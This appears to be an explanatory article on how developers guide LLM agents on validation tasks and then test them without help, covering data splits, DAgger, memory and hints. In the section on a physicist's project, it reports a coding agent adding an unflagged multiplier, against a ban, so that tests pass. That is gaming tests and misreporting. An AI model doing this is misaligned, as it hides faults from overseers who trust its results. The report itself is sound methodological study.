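# Guiding LLM Agents on Validation Tasks, Then Testing Them Without Human Help

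## Guided development and unassisted testing: the basic procedure

A large language model (LLM) takes in text and produces text. An LLM agent is an LLM that uses tools in a loop. It picks an action, such as running code or opening a web page, reads the result, and repeats this until it submits an answer or exhausts its budget. The scaffold is the software around the model. It contains the prompt (the instructions the model reads at the start), the tools, any memory kept between steps, and the logic that controls the loop. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide for outside evaluators from NAAIMES, defines both terms in much the same way. NAAIMES is an international network whose ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union.

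Agents seldom work well at the first attempt. When a developer sees an agent repeatedly search the wrong database, they might tell it so, rewrite the prompt, or build a better search tool. To find out how well the agent works without this help, developers usually guide it on one set of tasks, then stop and test it alone on a different set. Machine learning researchers have long tuned their systems on one portion of the data and kept another portion for the final measurement. Testing agents this way also requires withholding human help during that measurement.

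In the guided phase, a person may advise, correct or modify the agent. The tasks the agent works on during this phase form the validation set, and a test set of separate tasks is used for the final score. The names of these sets vary. METR (2024), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, calls the validation set the "dev set", and NAAIMES calls it the "tuning set". *Memento No More* (Alakuijala, Gao and colleagues, 2025) calls the guided tasks "training tasks" and uses "validation" for a small third portion of the data.

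Human input reaches an agent as live help or as retained guidance. A person gives live help while the agent is attempting the task being scored, by pointing out an error, supplying a missing fact or taking over a step. Retained guidance is whatever the guided phase leaves in the agent, whether a line in the prompt, an entry in memory, a new tool, changed code or changed weights (the numbers inside the model that training adjusts). Zou, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Based Human-Agent Collaboration and Interaction Systems*, sort human feedback by whether it comes before, during or after a task, and note that feedback after a task has no effect on that task but can help with later ones. The same correction can therefore be live help on the validation task where the person makes it and, if the developer stores it, retained guidance on every later task.

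An unassisted run, meaning one in which no person contributes to solving the task, can still depend heavily on retained guidance that people wrote beforehand. One task collection that Alakuijala and colleagues used, OfficeBench, asks an agent to carry out office jobs with email, calendars, documents and spreadsheets. Their base model solved 17.2% of the test tasks when its prompt included only descriptions of the relevant tools, and 89.1% when they added written explanations and examples of tool use for that kind of task. No one helped during either run.

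### The steps in order

The developer starts by choosing tasks and splitting them. NAAIMES recommends three non-overlapping portions: two to five items for exploring by hand, a tuning set of typically 70–80% of the items, and an evaluation set of 20–30% that nobody looks at during tuning. These percentages are only a rule of thumb, since what matters is the absolute number of tuning tasks. Agent tests are formally outside the document's scope, but it notes that many of its practices apply to them too. METR's protocol, which covers agents directly, suggests using the public part of its task collection for development and the unpublished part for the test. Alakuijala and colleagues held out 30% of each of their two collections, which contained 286 tasks from OfficeBench and 1,076 from ToolQA, a benchmark where the agent must look up answers in databases on subjects such as flights, businesses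 and academic papers.

In the guidance stage, Alakuijala and colleagues let their agent attempt the training tasks with little more than tool descriptions and formatting instructions, and watched where it went wrong. They then wrote hints in the form of worked examples, step-by-step strategies, and suggestions for how to reason at a difficult point. They trained the model to act without the hints as it would with them. Then they watched the agent again, wrote narrower hints for the remaining mistakes, and trained it once more.

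Much of this work overlaps with what evaluators call elicitation, which means working to bring out a model's capabilities after training. The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* gives carefully written prompts and access to external tools as examples. An evaluator who skips elicitation may conclude that a model is weak when the problem is a bad prompt.

When the guidance is finished, the developer freezes the agent, so its prompt, memory, tools, code and weights no longer change. NAAIMES calls for evaluators to record the model version, the company serving it, the exact version of the code and the settings. That record also lets an outsider confirm that the tested agent is the one the developer froze. Freezing means the developer can't improve the prompt after seeing a failure on a test task and then run the task again. A task used that way becomes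 part of the validation set, even if it is still labeled a test task.

Next the agent attempts the test tasks alone. A person may start the run and watch it, but does not help with the solution. Borderline cases, such as restarting a crashed machine, need their own rules. One attempt per task is usually too few. METR found large differences in success between repeated runs, even with identical agents and prompts. Under its protocol, an evaluator who needs to be 95% confident that a model falls below some threshold must either repeat the tasks until the confidence interval lies below it, with a correction for stopping early, or treat the model as above the threshold. The protocol also requires a computing budget of at least twice what human labour for the same task would cost, so that the agent does not fail merely because the run ended too soon. Alakuijala and colleagues ran three trials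 and reported the average with its standard error.

The last step is to report the results. A percentage alone leaves out most of what a reader needs. NAAIMES asks evaluators to record which settings they tried and discarded, and to label each log as a debugging, development or final test run. In its elicitation guidelines, METR (2024) asks researchers to read every test run that fell short of the best score and describe why the agent failed.

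### Capability and autonomy

The score from such a test is easy to misread if capability, meaning how well a task gets done, is confused with autonomy, meaning how little a person contributes to doing it. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, treat autonomy as a design decision about how far the developer means the agent to operate without its user. A very capable agent has low autonomy if it must consult its user before each action, and a mediocre one can have high autonomy if its job is simple and well defined. One can also count what the person did in a given run, which may not match the design, since a user may interrupt an agent that was built to work alone.

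A success rate measures only the first property. Suppose two agents each complete 80% of their tasks, one without help and the other with an engineer stepping in ten times per task. They get the same score, even though anyone choosing between them would see a difference. Combining the two properties into one figure, say by deducting points for each intervention, does not help much, because an agent that succeeds often with plenty of help could score the same as one that succeeds less often with none, and a reader could not tell them apart from the score.

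An unassisted score can also hide how well an agent would do with a little help. *AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2024) cites an experiment in which simple feedback raised the success rate of GPT-4, now an old model, from 0% to over 86% on a set of hard programming problems. Feng and colleagues make a related point about safety tests. They describe two agents trying to earn money, one that succeeds by itself and one that fails but would have succeeded if a user had clicked "approve" once. A pass-or-fail test of unaided work puts the two agents in different categories, though they pose similar risks in practice.

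An agent's success rate can rise because people are helping it more. Reporting the number of human interventions alongside the success rate at least partly addresses this problem. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) describes how the company's staff used its coding agent, Claude Code, between August and December 2025. The success rate on the hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3.

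Autonomy also comes in degrees, which Kapoor and colleagues illustrate with a data analyst. At one end, the analyst asks a chatbot for help with a bug and checks everything it produces. Further along, the analyst has an agent write and run the code for some charts, does not read every line, and steps in only if something looks wrong. At the far end, the analyst hands over a database of house sales, asks how a swimming pool affects the price, and leaves every choice to the agent, including the statistical method. The literature on oversight has names for the first two positions. According to *ProofAgent Harness* (2026), a person "in the loop" intervenes directly in the decisions, while a person "on the loop" monitors the system and intervenes when needed. Zou and colleagues call the far end delegation, in which the human gives instructions at the start and does not adjust the strategy as things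 develop.

One system can occupy several of these positions. In *A Flexible Multi-Agent LLM-Human Framework for Fast Human Validated Tool Building*, Daull, Bellot and colleagues (2025) tested their system, which builds software tools for drafting scientific documents. They ran it with human guidance throughout, fully automatically, and with guidance first and automation afterwards. The last mode scored highest. The experiment was small, with ten participants in one-hour sessions, and the score was based on similarity to existing documents, so the result is weak evidence about agents in general.

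In Anthropic's data from customers who build on its models, some form of human involvement accompanied 87% of agents' actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows, and that complex tasks may come disproportionately from experienced users, who give agents more independence.

### An invented example

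The following example and its numbers are hypothetical. A company is developing an agent that answers questions from its sales records. It randomly splits 200 tasks into 100 validation tasks and 100 test tasks, and the two sets are equally difficult. An engineer guides the agent through the validation tasks, stores the useful corrections in the agent's prompt and tools, and then freezes the agent. The company measures four success rates during this process.

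| Score | Tasks | Human contribution | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | Validation tasks, before any guidance | None | How well does the agent do alone, as first built? |
| 85% | Validation tasks, during the guided phase | Live help from the engineer | How much do the agent and the engineer get done together? |
| 72% | The same validation tasks, after the guided phase | Retained guidance only | How well does the agent do alone on tasks that someone has already guided it through? |
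| 58% | Test tasks, after the guided phase | Retained guidance only | How well does the agent do alone on new tasks of the same kind? |

Because the two sets are equally hard, 40% is also the best estimate of what the agent would have scored on the test tasks before any guidance. A press release could truthfully report any of the four figures as the agent's success rate. The figures differ for several reasons, which need separate treatment.

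### What the procedure is for

Developers test the agent unassisted partly to learn whether their guidance generalises to tasks they never saw. If the engineer in the example tells the agent that the March figures are in the second table, that helps with one task, whereas advice to check the column names before writing any query could help with hundreds. Both corrections may raise the validation score by the same amount, so developers need fresh tasks to see which one generalises. The kind of fresh task matters too. Alakuijala and colleagues think generalisation is harder on OfficeBench, where every task is unique, than on the ToolQA tasks they used, which come from 100 question templates.

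The other purpose is to decide how much to let an agent do without supervision. METR designed its protocol for such decisions, and proposes score thresholds for whether a company may safely hold a model's weights, use the model internally, release it or build a stronger version. *LLM-driven design of physics-constrained constitutive models* (2026) applies the same reasoning on a smaller scale, to a pair of agents that devise equations for how materials respond to force. One agent proposes an equation and the other inspects it. Without inspection, even a leading model, Claude Opus 4.7, produced physically invalid proposals about one time in ten, so the designers made inspection compulsory instead of letting the first agent decide when it was needed.

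Many organisations have so far chosen to keep a person involved. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) reports that 74% of those surveyed relied on people to check whether an agent's output was correct. In one case it describes, the agent only recommends actions and engineers carry them out. Individual users seem to rely more on experience than on formal tests. Anthropic found that new users of Claude Code let it act without approving each step in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. The experienced users were still watching it, since they interrupted it in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users.

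No test score is enough on its own to decide whether an agent should run unattended, because the decision also depends on how much harm a failure does and how easily someone can spot it. The hypothetical agent that scored 58% might be worth running unattended if its failures were obvious, such as faulty queries that return errors. If the wrong answers look just like the right ones, someone has to check all 100 to find the 42 that failed, and the company saves much less supervision than it might expect from an unassisted agent.

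## How a human guides an agent while it works

People can guide an agent by demonstrating a task, correcting a single step, giving a hint, commenting on a finished result, approving or rejecting a proposal, picking the best of several attempts, or writing the tests that the agent's work has to pass. These methods differ in how much of the work the person must review and how much information the agent gets. For example, Zou and colleagues note that ratings are easy to collect but give little indication of what to improve, while direct corrections are far more informative and take more effort.

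People seem to guide coding agents mostly before the agents start and after they stop. In *The Work Behind Delegation*, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) watched 19 experienced developers supervise coding agents on their own projects. The developers wrote a plan, watched the agent or turned to something else while it ran, and reviewed the result at the end. If something was wrong, they prompted the agent again or fixed it by hand. The researchers also sorted excerpts from 30 Reddit threads by the same stages, and found 204 about planning, 73 about monitoring a running agent, and 366 about reviewing finished work. Reddit posts are only a rough guide to how people spend their time, but these counts fit what the researchers saw in the sessions.

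### Demonstrations

To give a demonstration, a person does the task while software records it. The person needs to know how to do the task but doesn't need to see the agent. The agent receives a series of situations with the right action for each.

For *Instruction Agent* (2025), hired annotators carried out tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark of jobs in ordinary desktop software. A script recorded their clicks, their keystrokes and a screenshot before and after each action, and another program turned the recording into written steps for the agent. With these steps, the agent completed 12 of 20 tasks (60%) that three leading agents of the time had all failed. The researchers picked the tasks because the other agents had failed them, so the comparison overstates the benefit of the demonstrations.

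Newer results with robots are less encouraging. In *JustRUA* (Wang, Dang and colleagues, 2026), GPT-6 Astra controlled a simulated two-armed robot. It scored 38.0 out of 100 without demonstrations, 39.9 with a visual demonstration, and 35.2 with a text one. The researchers concluded that neither kind clearly helped, and both made each attempt more expensive. The demonstrations also drew on the tasks being scored, so even a large gain would have been hard to compare with an ordinary test result. More demonstrations do not always help either. *Embodied Task Agents Can Perform Fine Manipulation through Tactile In-Context Learning* (2026) gave the same model touch readings from a robot, and going from two demonstrations to four made it better at pulling out a key but worse at inserting a tube and lifting a bottle.

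A recording also contains only the situations the demonstrator encountered. Someone who does the task well rarely gets into trouble, so the agent rarely sees how to recover from it.

### Correcting the agent's own attempts

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, ran into this problem with the video game Super Mario Bros. They trained a program to imitate a planning algorithm that played almost perfectly. The planner always jumped over obstacles from some distance away. The imitator sometimes ended up right against an obstacle, where it had no example to follow, and got stuck. More recordings of the planner did not help, because the planner never got stuck.

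Their solution, DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), has the expert correct situations that the learner reaches by itself. It trains a policy, meaning a rule that picks an action for each situation, as follows:

1. Record the expert doing the task and train a first policy to imitate the recordings.
2. Let the current policy attempt the task. The expert may choose some of the actions, with a probability that shrinks toward zero over the rounds.
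3. For every situation that comes up, ask the expert for the right action, whatever the policy did there.
4. Add these answers to the data from all earlier rounds and train a new policy on everything.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for a fixed number of rounds, then keep the policy that does best on validation.

The advantage shows up in how errors grow with the length of the task. Let T be the number of steps, and let each step cost between 0 and 1, where 1 could stand for a mistake. J(π) is the expected total cost of the learner's policy π, and J(π*) is the expert's. Suppose that the learner disagrees with the expert with probability ε in the situations that the *expert* reaches. Then plain imitation guarantees only

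J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε.

The agent has T chances to make a mistake, and each mistake can lead it somewhere unfamiliar and spoil up to T steps. Ross and colleagues point to problems where the extra cost does grow with the square of T, so the bound is not just cautious.

Now suppose instead that ε is the disagreement rate in the situations that the *learner* reaches. The bound becomes

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + uTε,

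where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. When mistakes are easy to undo, u is a small constant and the extra cost grows in proportion to T.

DAgger reaches a bound of this second kind, plus a constant, after a number of rounds roughly proportional to uT. The proof assumes that the training loss is bounded and strongly convex (shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point), that the expert's share of the actions falls quickly enough, and that each round supplies plenty of data. The bound is useful only if some available policy can match the expert in messy situations as well as clean ones, because otherwise ε is large. If a mistake is irreversible, such as deleting the only copy of a file, u can be as large as T, and the bound again grows with the square of T. Training an LLM does not meet the convexity condition,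 so the theorem gives a reason to try DAgger on LLM agents but does not guarantee that the bound will hold for them.

In a hypothetical example, two agents each have a 1% chance of making a mistake at each step. The first learned only from perfect demonstrations, and after its first mistake it gets every later step wrong, so its answer at step t is wrong with probability 1 − 0.99^t. The second learned from corrections and recovers at the next step, so its chance of being wrong stays at 1% at every step.

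| Steps in the task | Expected wrong steps, no recovery | Expected wrong steps, immediate recovery |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.53 | 0.10 |
| 20 | 1.97 | 0.20 |
| 40 | 7.23 | 0.40 |

Each time the task doubles in length, the agent that cannot recover makes nearly four times as many mistakes, while the agent that can recover makes twice as many.

Ross and colleagues saw a similar contrast when a human expert taught a program to steer in a racing game. When the program only imitated the expert, it did not improve with more laps of data, because the expert's laps were all much alike. With DAgger, it stopped falling off the track after 15 rounds of one lap each.

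Later theory has narrowed the gap. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024), Foster, Block and Misra proved that plain imitation can also achieve linear growth if it uses the logarithmic loss, a standard way of scoring predictions during training. Their result requires that the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, that the learner applies one rule at every step, and that the learner's model can represent the expert's behavior exactly. They still think interactive correction probably has real benefits in practice that existing theory is too coarse to explain.

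Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections*, compared how a small LLM and a stronger expert LLM worked on software bugs. Although the small model had trained on the expert's demonstrations, its runs drifted further and further from the expert's after about the tenth turn. The researchers then let the small model start each task and had the expert take over at a random point. A model with 32 billion parameters solved 39.0% of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs, after training on 961 of these takeovers and 961 full demonstrations. The same model solved 36.0% after training on 3,000 full demonstrations.

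In *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026) stayed closer to the original algorithm by asking the teacher for the right action at every turn. Their 8-billion-parameter model solved 29.8% of the same benchmark, compared with 23.4% with plain imitation.

In both experiments the expert was another model, evidently because labeling every turn would be too much work for a person. Lauffer and colleagues mention runs of up to 80 turns. A person who labeled every turn of 100 runs that long would have to make 8,000 decisions, and for each one would need to have read everything the agent had read up to that point. Human supervisors more often step in only where they notice something wrong. This takes much less work, but bad steps that look reasonable at the time go uncorrected.

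### Comments on finished output

A person who comments on a finished result doesn't have to follow the run. They look at the program, picture or document and describe the symptom to the agent. This often works. One developer in Park and colleagues' study said that when they report a bug to the agent, "it usually fixes it". It works badly when several faults could produce the same symptom.

*The Observability Gap* (Wang and Wang, 2026) tested an extreme version of this kind of guidance. An agent based on Claude wrote scripts for Blender, a 3D graphics program, to build a scene with a house, two or three trees and one or two cars. It began with no ready-made functions. After each run, a person commented on the rendered picture without looking at the code. Functions validated by the person's verdict went into a library that the agent could use in the next cycle. A scene counted as a full success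 only if every object was present, stood on the ground, had a plausible size and did not collide with anything.

The researchers tried three levels of detail in the instructions, with ten runs each. All 30 runs failed on collisions, although the agent did write a useful library. Its functions for clearing the scene, importing objects and setting up lights closely resembled a human engineer's.

In one series of runs, the agent alternated between two faults as it responded to the person's comments. It first checked each new object for collisions with everything in the scene, including the ground. A tree standing on the ground touches it, so every position counted as a collision, and the search timed out before the agent could place any trees or cars. The evaluator saw a picture without them and reported them missing. The agent then rewrote its placement code and placed the trees and cars, but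 it left the house out of the collision checks, so objects overlapped. When the evaluator reported the overlap, the agent put everything back into the checks, and the search timed out again.

Those comments were all accurate. The evaluator could not see the collision check's list of objects, which was in the code, or the timeout, which happened while the script ran. Nobody could have worked out from the picture alone that the agent needed to leave the ground out of the check and keep the house in. The people who wrote the instructions for these runs had also asked for a check against all objects in the scene, so they were partly at fault.

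In a fourth condition, the researchers added an instruction to leave the ground out of the collision checks. The agent then produced working scenes within three cycles in each of three tests. This is good evidence that the agent could program well enough and had lacked one piece of information. It is weaker evidence that supervisors should be shown more, because the researchers gave the agent the answer without changing what the evaluator could see. The failed conditions also ran for only two cycles, and the study used one evaluator, one kind of task and one family of models.

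Wang and Wang suggest a middle course between looking only at pictures and reading all the code. The system could show the supervisor a summary of what ran, flag timeouts and repeated collisions, or draw debugging information over the picture. *ReSkill* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of what such records can do in robotics, although a coding agent reads them instead of a person. Each stage of a robot's task leaves a record of whether it passed, failed or could not be judged, along with the cause and the evidence. The coding agent uses these records to find the failing stage and revise only that. The median revision changed three functions, about 0.5% of a program, and average success on ten simulated tasks rose from 30.0% to 86.2% on the development set. The records account for only part of that gain, which comes from the whole method, including its rules for accepting changes.

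Supervisors cannot count on agents to produce good records unprompted. *Can Large Language Models Generate Observability-Aware Code?* (2026) examined the logging that coding agents wrote for 18 software systems. The agents were better at choosing where to put log statements than at recording the information needed for a diagnosis, and only a small fraction of failures left usable evidence. Newer agents also cannot replace a person who checks the rendered images. *VibePrevisBench* (2026), which tests them on building animated scenes in Blender, found that they inspect their own renders but fail to correct the errors, and that they assess their own work unreliably.

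### Choosing among attempts

A person can let the agent try several times and keep the best attempt instead of explaining what is wrong. They need to see the attempts side by side, and the only feedback they give is which one they prefer. The result can be no better than the best of those attempts.

An agent can also get a good result by working badly. Lauffer and colleagues kept only training runs whose code passed all the tests for the bug. In some of these runs, the agent had repeated an identical action three times in a row or issued 20 or more file-reading commands in succession. Such runs made up only 3.63% of the larger model's training data, but including them lowered its final score from 40.0% to 36.4%. Selection was automatic here, and a person who looked only at results would have kept the same runs.

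Luck can also make one version of an agent look better than another, especially with few attempts. Sun and colleagues run the old and new versions of a robot program on the same starting layouts, and when the results are close, they repeat the comparison on the layouts where the two versions' results differ. A person choosing between two versions of an agent could similarly give both the same validation tasks and rerun those that only one solved.

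### Tests written in advance

A supervisor who writes tests before the agent starts does not have to watch it, but has to know what a correct result looks like. The agent can run the tests repeatedly and see how far off its result is each time.

*Physics Is All You Need?* (Nguyen, 2026) describes how Nguyen, a physicist, supervised Claude Code over 12 working days and 57 sessions while it wrote about 2,100 lines of software for predicting how galaxies cluster. An established program called CLASS-PT already did this calculation, so it could serve as the oracle, a trusted source of right answers. The tests for each function were written before the function itself and compared its output with CLASS-PT's. They printed at most 10 lines on success and 20 on failure, to avoid using up the limited amount of text the model can read at once.

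The agent began every session with no memory of the previous ones, so a changelog recorded what it had tried and what had worked. Nguyen adapted this setup from Anthropic's project to build a C compiler with agents, and found two further rules critical. The first banned fudge factors, meaning corrections tuned only to make a test pass, and required the agent to treat even a 0.2% error as a sign of a real bug. The second required tests at several settings of the cosmological parameters, so that the agent could not fit its code to just one setting.

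Nguyen counted 15 problems. The agent solved ten alone, mostly errors of convention or transcription, by comparing its intermediate values with the oracle's until it found where they diverged. Nguyen sped up work on two more by noticing that some numbers had the wrong magnitude, which comparisons of the curves' shapes did not reveal. The other three needed the physicist: a design that could not represent the physics, a fudge factor that passed the tests, and finding the correct formula to replace it.

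### Hints and vetoes

The agent spent 33 of the 57 sessions on the faulty design. Six of the software's outputs were off by between 8% and 86%, and whenever the agent improved one of them, another got worse. Its code assumed that a damping effect is the same in all directions, but the effect depends on the angle to the observer's line of sight. No choice of coefficients could fix that. The changelog kept the agent from repeating old attempts, but the agent kept trying new coefficients.

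Nguyen first told the agent that its architecture might be wrong and asked it to reconsider. The agent defended the design and went back to adjusting coefficients. Nguyen then named the missing idea, direction-dependent damping, and proposed a new structure for the calculation. The agent built it in one session, and the errors fell to between 1% and 2%. The agent had already read the part of CLASS-PT that handles this effect, but it had lacked a reason to think that part mattered.

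A hint takes only a few words, but the person writing it has to understand the problem well enough to choose them. Alakuijala and colleagues likewise wrote their hints after watching where their agent went wrong. Nguyen did not test whether pointing the agent to the right section of CLASS-PT, without explaining the physics, would also have worked.

A veto gives the agent even less information, since the agent learns only that something is unacceptable. Two outputs still failed after the redesign, so the agent introduced a multiplier, searched for the value that gave the smallest errors, and settled on 0.27. All the tests then passed. The written instructions had banned fudge factors from the start, but the agent treated the multiplier as a free parameter in an existing formula and did not flag it.

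Nguyen asked what 0.27 stood for in the theory, and the agent confirmed that it came from neither CLASS-PT nor any derivation. Nguyen says that the tests already running at several parameter settings did not catch the patch. Setting the multiplier to zero exposed it, because errors rose above 1% in outputs that should not have needed the multiplier. This showed that the number was compensating for a structural fault. After the number was rejected, the agent still had no solution until Nguyen pointed out that the same direction-dependent damping belonged in this part of the calculation too. The fix then took three lines.

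Approval has the opposite weakness, because a person may accept something before its faults appear. One developer in Park and colleagues' study revised each plan with an AI until satisfied, and only then assigned the work. The developer said that a plan never captures everything they want, and that the agent's wrong guesses show only in the finished result.

Nguyen's count is 15, but the appendix says 13 or 14 would also be defensible. It also says that the record of who proposed each fix relies on Nguyen's memory, checked against the agent's review of its own logs. The appendix's breakdown differs from the main text's. It counts the rejection of 0.27 and the correct formula as one event, and reaches 15 by adding a change to how one test measured error. The ten events it credits to the agent alone include introducing the 0.27 patch, which hardly counts as solving a problem.

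Nguyen also stepped in only after several sessions without progress, and reports no case where the physicist's intuition was wrong or slower than leaving the agent alone. A supervisor who interrupted more often would probably have seen some. However, Nguyen now suggests calling in a person sooner, after roughly five to ten sessions without steady improvement, and estimates that this would have alerted a person to the faulty design at session 30 instead of session 56.

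## How guidance is kept after the human leaves

In Nguyen's project with Claude Code, guidance carried over from one session to the next through the written instructions, the changelog and the finished code. A developer who can train the model can also keep guidance by changing the model's weights.

Zhang (2026), in *Nurture-First Agent Development*, describes how agent software such as OpenClaw handles the written forms of guidance. Standing instructions enter the prompt at the start of every session and typically take up 10–15% of the text the model can read at once. Zhang advises limiting them to principles and pointers to details kept elsewhere. A skill is a folder of instructions and reference material for one kind of task, sometimes with scripts. The agent opens it only when the task seems to call for it. A case memory is a growing collection of notes about earlier work, which the agent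 searches when it needs one.

The table gives a rough comparison. Much depends on how carefully a developer uses each form.

| Form | Capacity | Cost | Ease of inspection | Risk of storing answers instead of methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing instructions | Small, because every line takes up room on every task | Cheap to write, but the model rereads them constantly | High, since they fit in one document | Moderate, because limited space favors general rules |
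| Case memory | Large, but only as useful as the search | Cheap to add to, with some extra reading per task | Each note is easy to read, thousands are not | High, because past cases contain their own answers |
| Code and skills | Large, if the agent picks the right one | Someone has to write and test them | High for a programmer, who can also run them | Moderate, mainly from fixed values in the code |
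| Weights | Large, though new training can disturb old abilities | A training run, then little per task | Low, since nobody can read a hint off the weights | High, and hard to detect without new tasks |

In the invented sales example, the engineer told the agent that the March figures were in the second table. The engineer could add this to the prompt, leave it in the case memory, or write a function that always opens the second table. Each would give the agent the answer to one question but no way of finding the right table next month. A reviewer could spot this problem by reading the prompt, memory or function. If the engineer had trained the correction into the weights, the reviewer would notice the problem only when the agent opened the wrong table in April.

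### Standing instructions and correction rules

Instructions are the quickest form of guidance to write, but they are also the quickest to become crowded as more are added. Alakuijala and colleagues measured this effect in *Memento No More*. When the prompt held only the hints for the current type of task, Llama-3.1-70B, a Meta model with downloadable weights, solved 96.9% of the ToolQA test tasks and 89.1% of the OfficeBench ones. When a single prompt held the hints for every type of task, and the agent had to find the relevant ones, it solved 88.4% and 81.3%. The researchers had kept inspecting failures and adding hints to the combined prompt until the success rate stopped rising, so more of this work would probably not have closed the gap.

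An agent can also disregard an instruction, as Claude Code did when it introduced the multiplier of 0.27 despite Nguyen's ban. Some developers therefore apply corrections outside the model. *AGENT GYM* (Ghiasnezhad Omran, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system, using invoice processing as its example. An expert who sees a wrong decision explains the correction in ordinary language, and an LLM drafts a rule made up of conditions and an action. Ordinary code then checks the conditions against that case and a sample of others. If the rule also catches cases it should leave alone, the LLM narrows it, up to three times. The expert then approves or rejects the rule. Once approved, the rule corrects the agent's output without changing the agent. Anyone can read the rule, see who approved it and switch it off.

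The LLM narrows a rule by adding conditions, such as a vendor's name or a range of amounts. This makes the rule safer, but a rule with enough conditions does little more than store an answer, because it will fix the invoice that prompted it and hardly any other. Ghiasnezhad Omran and colleagues report no accuracy figures for new or old invoices, so their paper is not evidence about how well such rules generalise.

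### Memories of past cases

*Learning from Supervision with Semantic and Episodic Memory* (Hassell, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of turning corrections into memory. An agent answered training questions, and a second model, the critic, saw each answer alongside the correct one. The critic then wrote a critique that restated the correct answer, explained why it was right, and drew a lesson for similar questions. The critique included the restatement because critics sometimes stuck to their own wrong answer even after seeing the right one. The correct answers came from existing datasets, and no person wrote any of the critiques.

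For each new question, the agent retrieved the five most similar training questions from episodic memory, with their answers and critiques. For the semantic memory, the critic condensed all the critiques into general advice that went into the prompt. The main baseline retrieved the same kind of examples with answers but no critiques, so the comparison shows what the critiques add.

The paper's headline gain of up to 24.8% is a difference in percentage points on a single task, where the model chooses the correct order of five items from four options. Mixtral 8x22B scored 60.8% on this task with labeled examples and 85.6% with both kinds of memory, using critiques from OpenAI's o4-mini. On the 250 held-out test questions, that is 62 more correct answers, far more than luck would explain. But o4-mini is a much stronger model, scoring 87.6% on this task with no examples at all, so its critiques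 may have passed on some of its skill as well as the information in the labels. When Mixtral wrote the critiques itself, its best score was 73.2%, a gain half as large.

Results elsewhere were mixed. With two OpenAI models, critiques rarely outperformed labeled examples on factual questions, and then only slightly, but they helped more often in predicting which games, books or films a particular user would pick. Mixtral and the small Llama 3.1 8B mostly did better on factual tasks with their own critiques, but mostly did worse on preference tasks.

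Case notes beat general rules in 12 of 14 comparisons with the OpenAI models, and bad general rules could make a model perform much worse. On the ordering task, Mixtral scored 60.4% with no memory but 27.6% when given only o4-mini's list of advice, which is barely better than guessing. Hassell and colleagues suggest that such summaries may be too general or full of statements that are correct but uninformative.

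Another experiment tested how readily a model follows a note that is wrong. The model received either an honest critique of the current question or one written to defend a false answer. On the ordering task, GPT-4o-mini got every question right with honest critiques and every question wrong with false ones, a difference of 100 percentage points in accuracy. An agent this receptive will follow a supervisor's mistake as readily as good advice, so someone needs to be able to find and delete the mistaken entry.

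Several newer experiments use agent tasks, which are very different from short questions. They let an agent collect notes on one set of tasks and then only read them on another. In *Selective Memory Retention for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), the agent wrote to its memory during 100 training tasks and then attempted 50 new ones. It solved 47 to 49, depending on the rule for choosing what to keep, compared with 39 without memory. *MIRIX-2.0* (2026) reports smaller gains over no memory, of 7.0 and 7.5 percentage points. Its held-out tasks came from ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, and WebShop, a mock online store. The gains varied by type of task, possibly because a retrieved routine can interfere when the agent already knows what to do.

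A memory can also make an agent worse overall. *AdMem* (2026) reports that an agent given procedures drawn from its successes scored lower than the same agent without memory on seven of eight domains, though each configuration was run only once. *Memory Tax* (2026) compares several memory methods with simply retrieving the most similar past runs. Methods that distilled past runs into strategies could do better than retrieval on web tasks, but several of them did worse on tool use.

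Most of these memories came from the agent's own runs, not from a supervisor. The experiment in *PlugMem* (2026) is closer to guided development. The agent built a memory on one set of web tasks, the researchers added a few human demonstrations, and the agent then attempted a separate set of tasks while largely unable to write new memories. Wherever the memory comes from, a developer should also run the agent without it, because otherwise nobody can tell whether it helped or hurt.

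Research on agents tends to favor general lessons over raw records, which seems to contradict what Hassell and colleagues found. *REM* (2026), citing earlier work, reports that abstract procedures transfer more reliably than detailed trajectories (records of everything the agent did). *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) also reports that raw trajectories can lower performance on new tasks where abstract insights do not. These findings may be compatible with Hassell and colleagues' because a critique of a single question is short and already contains an explanation, while a trajectory may run to dozens of steps, most of them specific to one file or web page. A case with an explanation is probably more useful than either a bare record or a page of advice drawn from hundreds of cases.

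Even a good note can go out of date. *Procedural Memory Under Change* (2026) points out that a memory can be relevant to the type of task and still rest on an assumption that no longer holds. If the company in the sales example renames its columns, every stored query that uses the old names will mislead the agent until someone removes it.

### Tools built with a person's help

A function does the same thing every time, and a programmer can test it separately from the agent. A developer can also freeze finished skills and try them on unseen tasks or layouts. The agent still has to know when to use each one. *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses* (2026) argues that research has focused more on what to store than on when an agent should use it. Many systems pick a skill because it resembles what is on the screen, regardless of how far the agent has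 got with the task.

Daull and colleagues' tool-building system keeps guidance in both code and prompts. One LLM agent proposes the next tool, another writes it, a third evaluates it, and a fourth stores it in a library. A person can rewrite an agent's instructions before it acts, or correct its output and choose among alternatives afterwards. The approved tools stay in the library, and the system adds the person's comments to the agents' prompts for later cycles.

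The researchers compared different ways of splitting an hour between human guidance and automatic work, along with two shorter automatic runs. Higher similarity scores are better.

| Human guidance | Automatic work | Average score | Top score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 minutes | None | 33.5 | 34.1 |
| None | 60 minutes | 36.8 | 38.8 |
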